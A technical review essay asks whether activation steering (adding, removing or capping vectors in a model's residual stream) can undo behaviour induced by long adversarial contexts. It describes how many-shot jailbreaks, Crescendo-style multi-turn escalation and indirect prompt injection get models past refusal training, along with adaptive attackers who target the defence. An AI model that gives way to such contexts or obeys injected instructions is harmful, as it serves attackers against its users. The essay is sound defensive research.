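# Can activation interventions counteract behavior induced by long adversarial contexts?

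## What long adversarial contexts do and what an activation intervention is

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Then, in post-training, they turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, keeps to a fairly stable character and refuses some requests. Both stages change the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Once the model is in service, the weights normally stay fixed, but the context changes from one use to the next. The context consists of the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the model has opened.

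The context alone can change a model's behavior a great deal. A model given a few English sentences with their French translations will translate the next English sentence without being asked. This is in-context learning, a change in behavior that comes from examples or text in the input, with no change to the weights. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with in-weights learning, which happens during training. In-context learning can also bring back behavior that post-training suppressed, and longer context windows give it far more room to do so. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a model could take in about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, the length of a long essay, and that a little over a year later some models could take in a million or more, the length of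 several long novels.

An activation intervention is an attempt to counter such a context by editing some of the numbers the model computes as it runs, without changing the text or the weights.

### Three kinds of hostile context

Many-shot jailbreaking is the purest case of a long adversarial context. A jailbreak is any input that bypasses a model's safety training. In this one, the attacker writes a long prompt containing an invented dialogue, in which an assistant readily complies with harmful requests, and puts the real request at the end. Each question and answer in the dialogue is one shot. According to Anthropic, the model usually still refuses after a handful of shots, but a very large number can override the refusal. The attack works through the number of shots, so none of them has to be clever.

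A conversation of many turns can have a similar effect with far less text. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024) introduced *Crescendo*, a technique that opens on an innocuous topic and moves toward the attacker's goal in small steps, each building on the model's last answer. The model therefore writes half of the context that undoes its refusal. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) suggest that this may work because no single message carries explicitly harmful content, so the model's internal state stays in a region typical of benign exchanges, even when it gives an answer that it would have refused to give if asked directly.

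Conversations can also go wrong without an adversary. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses the term persona drift for a model's slide away from its trained default character into odd or harmful behavior. Some of the cases it describes begin with a deliberate jailbreak and some with a user who escalates slowly, but others arise from the conversation's topic alone. Preventing drift in an ordinary conversation is easier than preventing it when someone is trying to defeat the intervention, so success in ordinary conversations is not evidence that an intervention will work against an adversary.

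Hostile text can also reach a model that is working as an agent, meaning that it calls tools, reads the results and acts on them. A web page or email that the agent opens may contain an instruction, and the agent may obey it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes it as text that arrived as data but that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker only has to put the text where the agent will read it. The retrieved material may run to many pages, but the hostile passage can be a sentence or two, so the attack depends less on accumulated examples than on the model mistaking data for instructions.

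### Layers, the residual stream and the cache

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers; GPT-3 (2020) has 96. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from and adds its output to. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. In most work on steering, it is the state of the residual stream at that point.

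Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The other part, a small network known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. If x is the residual stream of token number i at the start of a layer, then, leaving out some technical detail,

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

next xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Both lines are additions, which makes editing practical. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it. The same is true of a vector that an engineer adds by hand.

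Attention is also how a long prompt influences the model's answer. For each token, each attention layer computes a key, which affects how much weight later tokens give to that token, and a value, which is the content they receive from it. These do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. Once the model begins its answer, a prompt with hundreds of examples of bad behavior affects that answer through the cache.

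The timing of an edit therefore matters. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe two ways a change to one activation spreads: upward through the later layers for the same token, and forward to later tokens. The forward effect continues after the edit stops. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) gives an example in which the researchers edit one token at layer 29 while the model reads the prompt, then switch the edit off. The token's keys and values in layers 30 to 35 can still carry the change into the answer, but its cache up to layer 29 and the cache of every earlier token stay the same. An edit that begins only when the model starts to answer leaves the whole cached prompt unchanged and has to counteract it at every step. Russinovich instead edits only the retrieved text, as the model reads it, so the answer draws on a cache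 that already contains the correction. Belitsky and colleagues add vectors directly to the stored keys and values rather than editing activations.

### Making a steering vector

To edit an activation usefully one needs to know which way to push it. The standard recipe takes two sets of prompts that differ in the behavior of interest, runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

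v = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

The result is a steering vector. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), early work by Turner and colleagues in 2023 took the difference in activations between opposing prompts, and Rimsky and colleagues then averaged over many examples to get a more stable direction. If set A holds harmful requests and set B harmless ones, the vector is a candidate for the refusal direction, whose presence makes a chat model refuse. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computes such a difference for every layer and several token positions, then keeps the one that best controls refusal on separate validation prompts.

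The choice of the two sets determines what the vector represents. *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds its rejection direction by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered, so the harmfulness of the requests largely cancels out. Other researchers extract a function vector from in-context examples. This vector can make the model perform the demonstrated task without the examples.

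All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a straight direction in activation space. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) judge that the evidence supports a weak version (some concepts work this way) much better than a strong one (all do). Models also seem to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. The directions then overlap, so pushing along one may disturb others.

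### Three ways to edit an activation

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (8, 6.5) on harmful requests and (5, 2.5) on harmless ones. The difference is v = (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing v by its length gives a direction of length one, d = (0.6, 0.8). The component of an activation h along d is the dot product h·d, which is 10 for the harmful average and 5 for the harmless one. In this toy example, a high component means the model refuses.

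The simplest edit adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + m·d

The number m sets the strength, and a negative m subtracts. Every activation moves by the same amount wherever it started.

Removal, also known as directional ablation, deletes whatever component the activation has along d:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Capping changes the activation only if its component has left a permitted range, and then only back to the limit. For a lower limit τ (tau), Lu and colleagues write it as

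h′ = h − d·min(h·d − τ, 0)

If the component is already above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. Replacing min with max keeps the component at or below τ instead of at or above it.

The table shows the effect of these edits on the activations for three requests: a harmful request at the end of a hostile context, which has pulled the component along d down to 6; a harmful request on its own; and a harmless request. Each cell gives the new activation and, after the semicolon, its component along d.

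| Edit | Harmful request, hostile context: (6, 3); 6 | Harmful request alone: (7, 6); 9 | Harmless request: (5, 2.5); 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add, m = 3 | (7.8, 5.4); 9 | (8.8, 8.4); 12 | (6.8, 4.9); 8 |
| Subtract, m = −3 | (4.2, 0.6); 3 | (5.2, 3.6); 6 | (3.2, 0.1); 2 |
| Remove | (2.4, −1.8); 0 | (1.6, −1.2); 0 | (2, −1.5); 0 |
| Cap, floor τ = 8 | (7.2, 4.6); 8 | (7, 6); 9 | (6.8, 4.9); 8 |

Addition brings the first request back to 9, where it would have been without the hostile context, but it overshoots on the second and moves the harmless request most of the way toward refusal. Zhao and colleagues criticize real systems that use one fixed strength for the same reason: it is too weak for some attacks and causes false refusals of honest requests. The cap leaves the second request alone but raises the harmless one as far as addition does. Because the cap sets a floor, it leaves normal,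 acceptable behavior unchanged only if that behavior already sits above the floor, which depends on the chosen direction and not on the formula.

Removal has a different weakness, which is that it sets the component to zero, and zero may not be a neutral value. In the example, harmless requests average 5, so an activation with component 0 lies well outside the range the model normally produces. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this point about real models, some of which produce nonsense when the component is removed.

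The location of the edit also matters. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer but remove the direction at every layer, and they apply both edits to all tokens. Russinovich rescales each edited activation to its original length, so the edit changes only its direction. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) lists newer variants that apply the edit only under certain conditions, vary its strength during generation, or replace the addition with a rotation. Most of these refine the three operations above.

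### What the attacker controls

An edit that stops one attacker may not stop another. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates what attackers can do from what they know. They may be able to query the model, alter documents it will later read, or change its parameters. Their knowledge may range from almost nothing about the model (black-box) to its full weights (white-box).

The weakest attacker controls text and does not know that a defence exists. This attacker sends prompts or plants passages that worked elsewhere. These attacks are static because the attacker chose them before the defence was applied.

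An adaptive attacker still controls only text, but knows the defence or can query it, and designs the attack against it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) grades such attackers by access: some see only the model's text, some also see its output probabilities, and some can inspect every internal number and compute how each would respond to a change in the input. Following a long-standing rule in cryptography, the paper argues that an evaluation should assume the attacker knows how the system works, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once the secret is out. Russinovich accepts this and assumes the attacker may have the steering vector and its strength.

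No activation edit can protect a downloadable model from the person running it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes such an edit as "a transient intervention on the runtime state". It is part of the software that runs the model, so anyone who runs their own copy can leave it out. Arditi and colleagues show that they can also disable refusal permanently with a small change to the weights. An edit can still protect a deployment that the attacker doesn't control, even if the attacker has the weights. For example, an attacker may have downloaded and studied the same open model that a company uses for its email agent, without being able to change what runs on the company's server.

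### Four tests for an intervention

The first test is restoration, meaning that with the edit on and the hostile context present, the model should behave as it does with neither. A low attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the harmful output or action) is not enough, because a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish also scores zero. The restored behaviour is a refusal at the end of a many-shot prompt, but for an agent that has opened a poisoned email, it is finishing the job the user asked for. Russinovich therefore compares task performance with that of the undefended model when there is no attack, and rejects any defence that reaches a zero attack success rate by making the model stop acting.

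The edit must also leave legitimate uses of long context intact. This is hard because harmful and useful in-context learning look much alike. Anthropic reports that performance on benign tasks improves with the number of examples along the same type of curve as the attack's effectiveness. An edit that made the model learn less from its context would stop many-shot jailbreaking, but it would also make the model worse at learning from translation examples, using a long technical manual, or writing a villain consistently with a novelist's earlier chapters.

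Third, the intervention has to keep working as the context grows. In the toy model, adding 3 repairs a context that has pulled the component from 9 down to 6. If a longer context pulls it down to 1, the same edit brings it back only to 4. A floor of 8 would raise the component to 8 in both cases, which is the best argument for capping, though a context may also act through directions that the cap does not cover. Testing at a single length is not enough to determine whether an intervention prevents the harmful behavior or only delays it. When Anthropic fine-tuned a model (trained it further) to refuse prompts that looked like many-shot attacks, the attacker needed more examples, but the model still eventually gave harmful answers.

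The last test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows which direction the defender edits. The attacker can look for wording that gets the harmful output without moving the activation along that direction, or that moves the activation further than the edit can offset. The result depends on how hard the attacker tried. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, lets the adaptive attacker query the defended agent for up to ten rounds, so a defence that survives this test may still fail against an attacker who has thousands of rounds.

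## Many-shot jailbreaking and the effect of the number of examples

In many-shot jailbreaking, the likelihood of a harmful answer depends on the number of harmful examples in the prompt, and an activation edit has to counteract that relationship. Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in 2024, on models released mostly in 2023, and later work on defences builds on their results.

### The 2024 experiments

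The researchers attacked Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, using three kinds of final question. Some were requests for dangerous or dishonest help, for instance with weapons or disinformation. Others were yes-or-no questions from a test for malign personality traits such as psychopathy. The rest were harmless questions placed after examples of an assistant insulting its user, and the attack succeeded if the model replied with an insult.

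On Claude 2.0 the attack failed completely with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. For the dangerous requests, the share of harmful answers showed no sign of levelling off even with prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the malign answers on the personality test. Before publishing the details, Anthropic shared them confidentially with academics and competing companies and put some first mitigations in place.

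When the final request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone had no effect, but a mixture of every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception itself. Given enough variety, the model seems to learn a general habit of complying rather than a habit tied to one topic. This makes it slightly more plausible that an intervention on a single activation direction could cancel the effect.

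### The power law

The share of harmful answers is a coarse measure. If a model refuses 100 times out of 100, the count can't show whether the last 50 shots brought it closer to complying. So Anthropic also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers, expressed as a negative log-likelihood, −log P. This is zero when an answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law in the number of shots n:

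−log P(harmful answer) = C·n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, the exponent α sets how quickly additional shots lower it, and K is a floor that remains however many shots the attacker adds. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where C determines the intercept and α determines how steeply the line falls.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. If C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, then −log P is 8 after one shot, a probability of about 0.03%. After 64 shots it is 8/√64 = 1, a probability of about 37%. The table compares this undefended model with three defences, each changing one number.

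| Model | 16 shots | 64 shots | 256 shots | 1,024 shots | Shots needed for 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 14% | 37% | 61% | 78% | 64 |
| Higher intercept (C = 16) | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% | 256 |
| Smaller exponent (α = 0.25) | 2% | 6% | 14% | 24% | 4,096 |
| Higher floor (K = 2) | 2% | 5% | 8% | 11% | never |

Doubling C, halving α and raising the floor all look equally good at 16 shots. But doubling C only makes the attacker use four times as many shots to reach any given probability of success. Halving α squares the number of shots needed, so 64 becomes 4,096, and the 256 shots that gave the attacker a 61% chance become 65,536. With the higher floor, the probability never exceeds 14%, however many shots the attacker uses.

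Anthropic took the similarity between this curve and the one for harmless in-context learning as some evidence that the two share a mechanism. The evidence is suggestive at best, because different mechanisms can produce the same shape. Anthropic's researchers found two mechanisms that produce power laws in a simplified model of induction heads (attention components that find an earlier pattern in the text and continue it). Bigelow and colleagues explain the effect of added examples with a Bayesian model. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster from the examples, including the harmful ones.

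### What training and warnings changed

Anthropic tracked how the curve changed during supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for the better ones. Both of these standard post-training stages raised the intercept without reducing the exponent.

Training directly against the attack did no better. The researchers fine-tuned a model on benign replies to attacks of up to ten shots, then tested it on attacks of up to 30 shots. They also included attacks of up to ten shots in the reinforcement learning of a smaller Claude 2.0 model. In both cases the intercept rose, while the exponent and K barely changed.

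Anthropic acknowledges that a higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak can lower the intercept again, which may undo much of the training's benefit. Changing the speaker labels in the invented dialogue also changed the intercept but not the slope, and appeared to help the attacker.

Defenses that add text to the prompt varied widely in effectiveness. On requests involving deception, a 205-shot attack succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced this only to 54%, while putting a written warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anthropic did not measure how the warning affects performance on legitimate tasks, but it is an easy baseline to implement, and an activation edit that needs access to the model's internals should outperform it on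 at least one measure.

### Fine-tuning that flattened the curve

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a more encouraging result with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They tried two measures, alone and together.

One measure was input cleaning. A company that hosts a chat model can strip the special tokens that mark each speaker's turn from whatever a user submits, so the attacker has to invent substitute labels for the fake dialogue. The other measure was fine-tuning on about 4,000 examples. These included attacks that ended in a proper answer, half with the genuine speaker tokens and half with invented labels. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles, which Ackerman and Panickssery included to preserve in-context learning.

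They then ran 100 attacks from each of four datasets, using 28 shots for the third set of harmful requests and 48 for the other three datasets. The table gives the percentage of answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated appropriate.

| Dataset | No defence | Input cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
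| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

A second judge, GPT-4, agreed closely with the first except on insults with input cleaning, where it approved 46%. Cleaning alone may look better here than it would elsewhere. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model sometimes fails to recognize text with invented labels as a dialogue, and a larger model may not have this weakness.

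The slopes are more informative than the percentages because they indicate the effect of adding more examples. On the insults, the slope was −0.013 both with no defence and with input cleaning alone. Fine-tuning brought it to 0.001, and fine-tuning plus input cleaning brought it to 0.005, so extra examples no longer helped the attacker. Fine-tuning also removed the downward slope on two of the three sets of harmful requests. On the first set, the slope was still −0.011, half the slope with cleaning alone.

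This contradicts Anthropic's finding that fine-tuning moves only the intercept. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their result to the invented labels in their training data. The lengths of the training and test attacks may matter as much. Anthropic trained on at most ten shots and tested on 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on no more than 48. They showed that a model can learn to resist attacks no longer than those it saw in training, which is easier than resisting longer ones.

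On the first set, they estimate by extrapolation that the attack would begin to work on the fine-tuned model at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window of 8,192. However, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, easily long enough for a 256-shot attack.

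The fine-tuned model did about as well as the original on the one task used to measure ordinary in-context learning, which was to work out from up to 64 examples, with no instructions, that it should label each digit in a string as odd or even. The number puzzles in the training data may have helped. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that was not significant, and wrongful refusals became rarer. The only visible drawback was in long, friendly conversations, where neither model produced anything inappropriate but judges comparing answers side by side preferred the original model's by more than two to one.

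Ackerman and Panickssery also tried activation steering, without success. They wanted to make the model more aware of who had written each piece of text, so that it would treat the fake assistant's answers as the user's work rather than its own. They built one vector from the difference between user and assistant labels and another from the text inside those labels, and took a third from earlier work on how a model recognizes its own writing. They applied these at many layers and strengths, but every version was either too weak to affect the jailbreak or strong enough to disrupt normal in-context processing as well. Fine-tuning the model with the vectors present, so that it could learn to use them, did not reliably work better than fine-tuning alone.

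This result is direct but narrow evidence against undoing many-shot jailbreaking by steering. All three vectors represented authorship, so the failure does not rule out vectors that represent refusal, harmfulness or the habit of complying that the examples demonstrate. The result also shows how hard it can be to find a steering strength that stops the attack without impairing ordinary in-context learning.

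### Length or content?

Kim and colleagues question how much of the effect comes from the model learning from the examples. In tests on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, they filled a 128,000-token context with 128, 512 or 2,048 examples. The success rate depended mainly on the length of the context and much less on the number of examples. The topic of the examples made no consistent difference. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Even meaningless text could weaken refusals.

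Attack success also did not rise smoothly with context length. It typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again close to the maximum length. This pattern is hard to reconcile with learning that simply accumulates, but the results are not directly comparable with Anthropic's power law, which describes likelihoods, because Kim and colleagues counted successful attacks.

Two details limit this finding. First, most of these tests opened with a malicious role-play instruction. When the opening instruction was safe, the models mostly resisted, and their resistance weakened mainly near the maximum length. Length may therefore have amplified an instruction that already pushed the model toward compliance, rather than causing compliance by itself. Second, the content of the examples mattered a great deal in the one model that Kim and colleagues tested before instruction tuning, a version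 of Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful examples made it more vulnerable, but harmless ones did not. After tuning, it was more resistant to harmful examples and less resistant to harmless ones.

Some activation interventions subtract a vector for the behavior that the examples demonstrate, so it matters whether refusal weakens because of the examples or because the prompt is long. If length is the cause, there may be no demonstrated behavior to extract, and the subtraction would remove something that isn't causing the problem. An edit that pushes the model back toward refusal could still work, since it doesn't depend on the cause. An experiment can separate the two explanations by including a control prompt of equal length filled with harmless text. If the vector taken from harmful examples also restores refusal on that prompt, it is probably not specific to what the examples taught.

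Pushing models toward refusal can also cause problems, because long contexts do not affect every model's refusal rate in the same way. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave AI agents harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to 40% or less. Grok had not necessarily become more dangerous, because its score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero at 200,000 tokens. A fixed push toward refusal might restore Grok's refusal rate but not its ability to do the work, and it would move GPT-4.1-nano further from its original behavior.

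### How newer models fare

Plain many-shot jailbreaking is much less effective against strong recent models than it was against Claude 2.0, but it still sometimes works. The most useful comparison comes from *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which measured several undefended models before testing a defence. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the attack's success rate peaked at 63.5% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 39.5% against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper is inconsistent about how many shots produced these peaks, giving 32 in one place and 64 and 256 in another. With 32 shots, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256, it reached 10.7% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3.

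Even these rates may be too high. An automatic judge (Llama Guard 3) decided whether each answer was harmful. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that this kind of judge can label an answer harmful when the model merely repeated text from the hundreds of harmful answers in its prompt. That study used a stricter score with 0 to 256 shots and still found that unmodified models' answers became more harmful as the number of shots grew.

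Public evidence on newer systems is less specific. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) failed to jailbreak GPT-5.4 with a few harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form, but this is a much weaker test than using hundreds. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories". Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. However, Fable runs behind separate classifiers that block some requests, so this result doesn't show how the underlying model alone would respond to 256 harmful examples.

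Steering experiments need access to a model's activations, so outside researchers run them on open models, often small ones like Llama-3.1-8B. These are also the models on which the attack still works well. An edit that cuts the attack's success rate from 60% to 10% on such a model would only bring it to about GPT-4o's rate without any edit.

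## Subtracting function vectors and jailbreak vectors

If hundreds of harmful examples teach a model to comply, the most direct remedy would be to find what it learned from them in its activations and subtract it. For this to work, a single vector has to represent what the model learned, and subtracting that vector has to remove the behavior even though the model can still read the examples. There is good evidence for the first condition on simple tasks with a handful of examples. Evidence for the second is thin, and there does not seem to be a published test of subtracting a function vector during a many-shot jailbreak. The nearest experiments subtract vectors computed from short jailbreaks.

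### Extracting a function vector

Two groups discovered these vectors at about the same time. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" (the right answer is "Yellow"). The model has to answer at the last arrow, so information about the task must reach that token. But the arrow's activation also reflects the query, corn. To get a vector that depended only on the examples, they substituted a dummy query, such as "Plum", and recorded the arrow's activation at a middle layer. Then they ran the model on a real query with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation with the recorded one. Across 18 simple tasks and models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy the models had with the examples. With neither examples nor vector, they reached only 10–20%.

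Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the vector to its source. An attention layer consists of several heads, each of which reads from earlier tokens in its own way and adds its own vector to the residual stream. GPT-J, one of the models they studied, has 448 heads. Their procedure finds the few that carry the task:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms, and average each head's output at the last token.
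2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything and the model is more likely to get the antonym wrong.
3. Run the shuffled prompts again, each time replacing one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If it goes from 10% to 16%, say, the head scores 6 points.
4. Average the scores over many tasks, keep the highest-scoring heads (10 in GPT-J, 100 in Llama 2 70B), and add up their averages from step 1.

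The result is the function vector for task t, where A is the set of selected heads and āₕ(t) is the average output of head h on that task:

v(t) = Σ āₕ(t), summed over the heads h in A

Todd and colleagues added this vector at the last token of prompts with no examples, about a third of the way through the model's layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples, so in GPT-J the vector produced a little over half of the accuracy gain that the examples did.

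A steering vector is usually a difference between two averages, but this function vector is a plain sum. It therefore also contains what the selected heads add on any prompt with examples, regardless of the task. Subtracting it would remove that general part too.

### Starting a task and stopping it

Inserting a vector into a prompt without examples shows that the vector is enough to start the task, but not that removing it would stop the task while the examples are still in the context. The model can keep reading the examples from its cache.

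In one experiment, Hendel and colleagues kept examples of one task in the prompt and overwrote the last token's activation at one layer with the vector for another task. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from capitalization, the model capitalized the letter 77% of the time. It gave the first item of a list 78% of the time when the examples showed the last, and it produced gerunds 95% of the time when they showed the past tense. The model thus relied mostly on the vector at that layer, and what it read from the examples afterwards did little to restore the original task.

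This is the most encouraging result here for a defender, but the experiment replaced the old vector with one that gave the model something else to do, whereas subtraction puts nothing in its place. The answers were also only one token long. A harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and the model can rebuild the vector from the cached examples at each one, so a defence would have to repeat the edit throughout the answer.

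The strength of the edit is another problem. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) built function vectors for the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each vector with the natural difference in activation between a prompt with correct examples and the same prompt with shuffled answers. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. For comparison, they also restored the correct-prompt activations at every remaining layer, which produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The full-length vectors had 54% of that effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but less than 2% when scaled down to the natural length. Copying the natural activation at a single layer also did almost nothing.

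The choice of layer probably explains part of this. Shih and colleagues edited layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, but the heads that supplied the vectors are in later layers, so the natural activation at the edited layer could not yet contain their output. Hendel and colleagues instead searched for the layer where overwriting worked best. Choice of layer also matters for a defender, because subtracting a function vector at a layer before the heads that produce it can't remove their contribution.

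The lengths are also a reason not to reuse, for subtraction, a strength that works for insertion. In Qwen, the natural difference had a length of about 2.7 and the effective vector about 211. Even if both pointed in the same direction, subtracting the full vector would overshoot by about 208.

Shih and colleagues also tested whether the vector represents a correct answer in the abstract. They kept the task fixed but let the prompt assign the correct answer to either of two arbitrary labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of pairs and Llama on 70%. If the vector represented correctness, its push should have moved to the other label when the assignment changed. Let g₀ and g₁ be the vector's effect on the model's preference for label 0 over label 1 when label 0 and label 1, respectively, is correct. Then

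S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

S is the part of the effect that follows the assignment, and T is the part that stays with the same literal label. S was negative in both models (−0.32 in Qwen and −0.25 in Llama), so this part pushed them away from the correct label. T was −1.09 in Qwen and 0.23 in Llama.

The steering effect therefore did not follow the remapping, and some of it remained tied to particular words. A vector from a many-shot jailbreak might likewise represent the words the invented assistant uses to agree, more than the habit of agreeing. Subtracting it could change how a harmful answer begins without preventing the answer.

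### Switching off the heads

Disabling attention heads while the examples are in the prompt is a better test of whether a task depends on those heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using ten-example prompts and 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared the heads that Todd's method selects with induction heads, the pattern-continuing heads in Anthropic's simplified account of the power law. In each model, they disabled between 1% and 20% of all heads by replacing their outputs with averages.

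Disabling the function-vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, once Yin and Steinhardt excluded the induction heads that also ranked among the top function-vector heads. Without that exclusion, induction heads had seemed to matter too.

So these models need their function-vector heads for few-shot learning, but the heads are not specific to one task. Yin and Steinhardt selected them on 26 tasks and measured the damage from switching them off on 19 others. Switching them off would therefore impair useful in-context learning too.

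Results from tests with ten examples don't establish which heads matter when there are hundreds. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Many-shot jailbreaking combines a demonstrated behavior with a very long text, so it could depend on both kinds of head.

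Some of the heads that respond to a demonstrated task also suppress the correct answer. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three small Pythia models on prompts with four examples of a hidden rule, such as answering A if two numbers add up to more than 7 and B otherwise. Wang uses "writers" for the heads that support the correct label and "cancellers" for those that suppress it. Disabling the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family. In one combination, disabling the writers lowered the odds of the correct label over the wrong one by about 22% on average, disabling the cancellers raised them by about 34%, and disabling both left them almost unchanged.

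A defender who removes everything that responds to the harmful examples could therefore remove the model's resistance along with what it learned from them, and in the worst case the model would comply more readily than before. This is only a possibility, since Wang's models were small and not very good at the task. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4% accuracy on a choice between two labels. The heads' roles also depended on the task. One group suppressed correct answers on a number rule but supported them on antonyms, so a defender could not safely choose heads using harmless tasks and assume they play the same role in a jailbreak.

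### Whether the examples add up

A defender also needs to know how each example contributes to the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that the vector is a linear combination of the examples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea, mainly on the small model gemma-2-2b. For each example they blocked attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query, and extracted a function vector vᵢ. They then looked for weights wᵢ, the same for a whole batch of prompts, that would rebuild the vector for the full prompt:

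v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The rebuilt vectors closely matched the real ones, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means an identical direction. The sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation. When the researchers inserted the rebuilt vector into prompts without examples, it recovered most of the real vector's effect.

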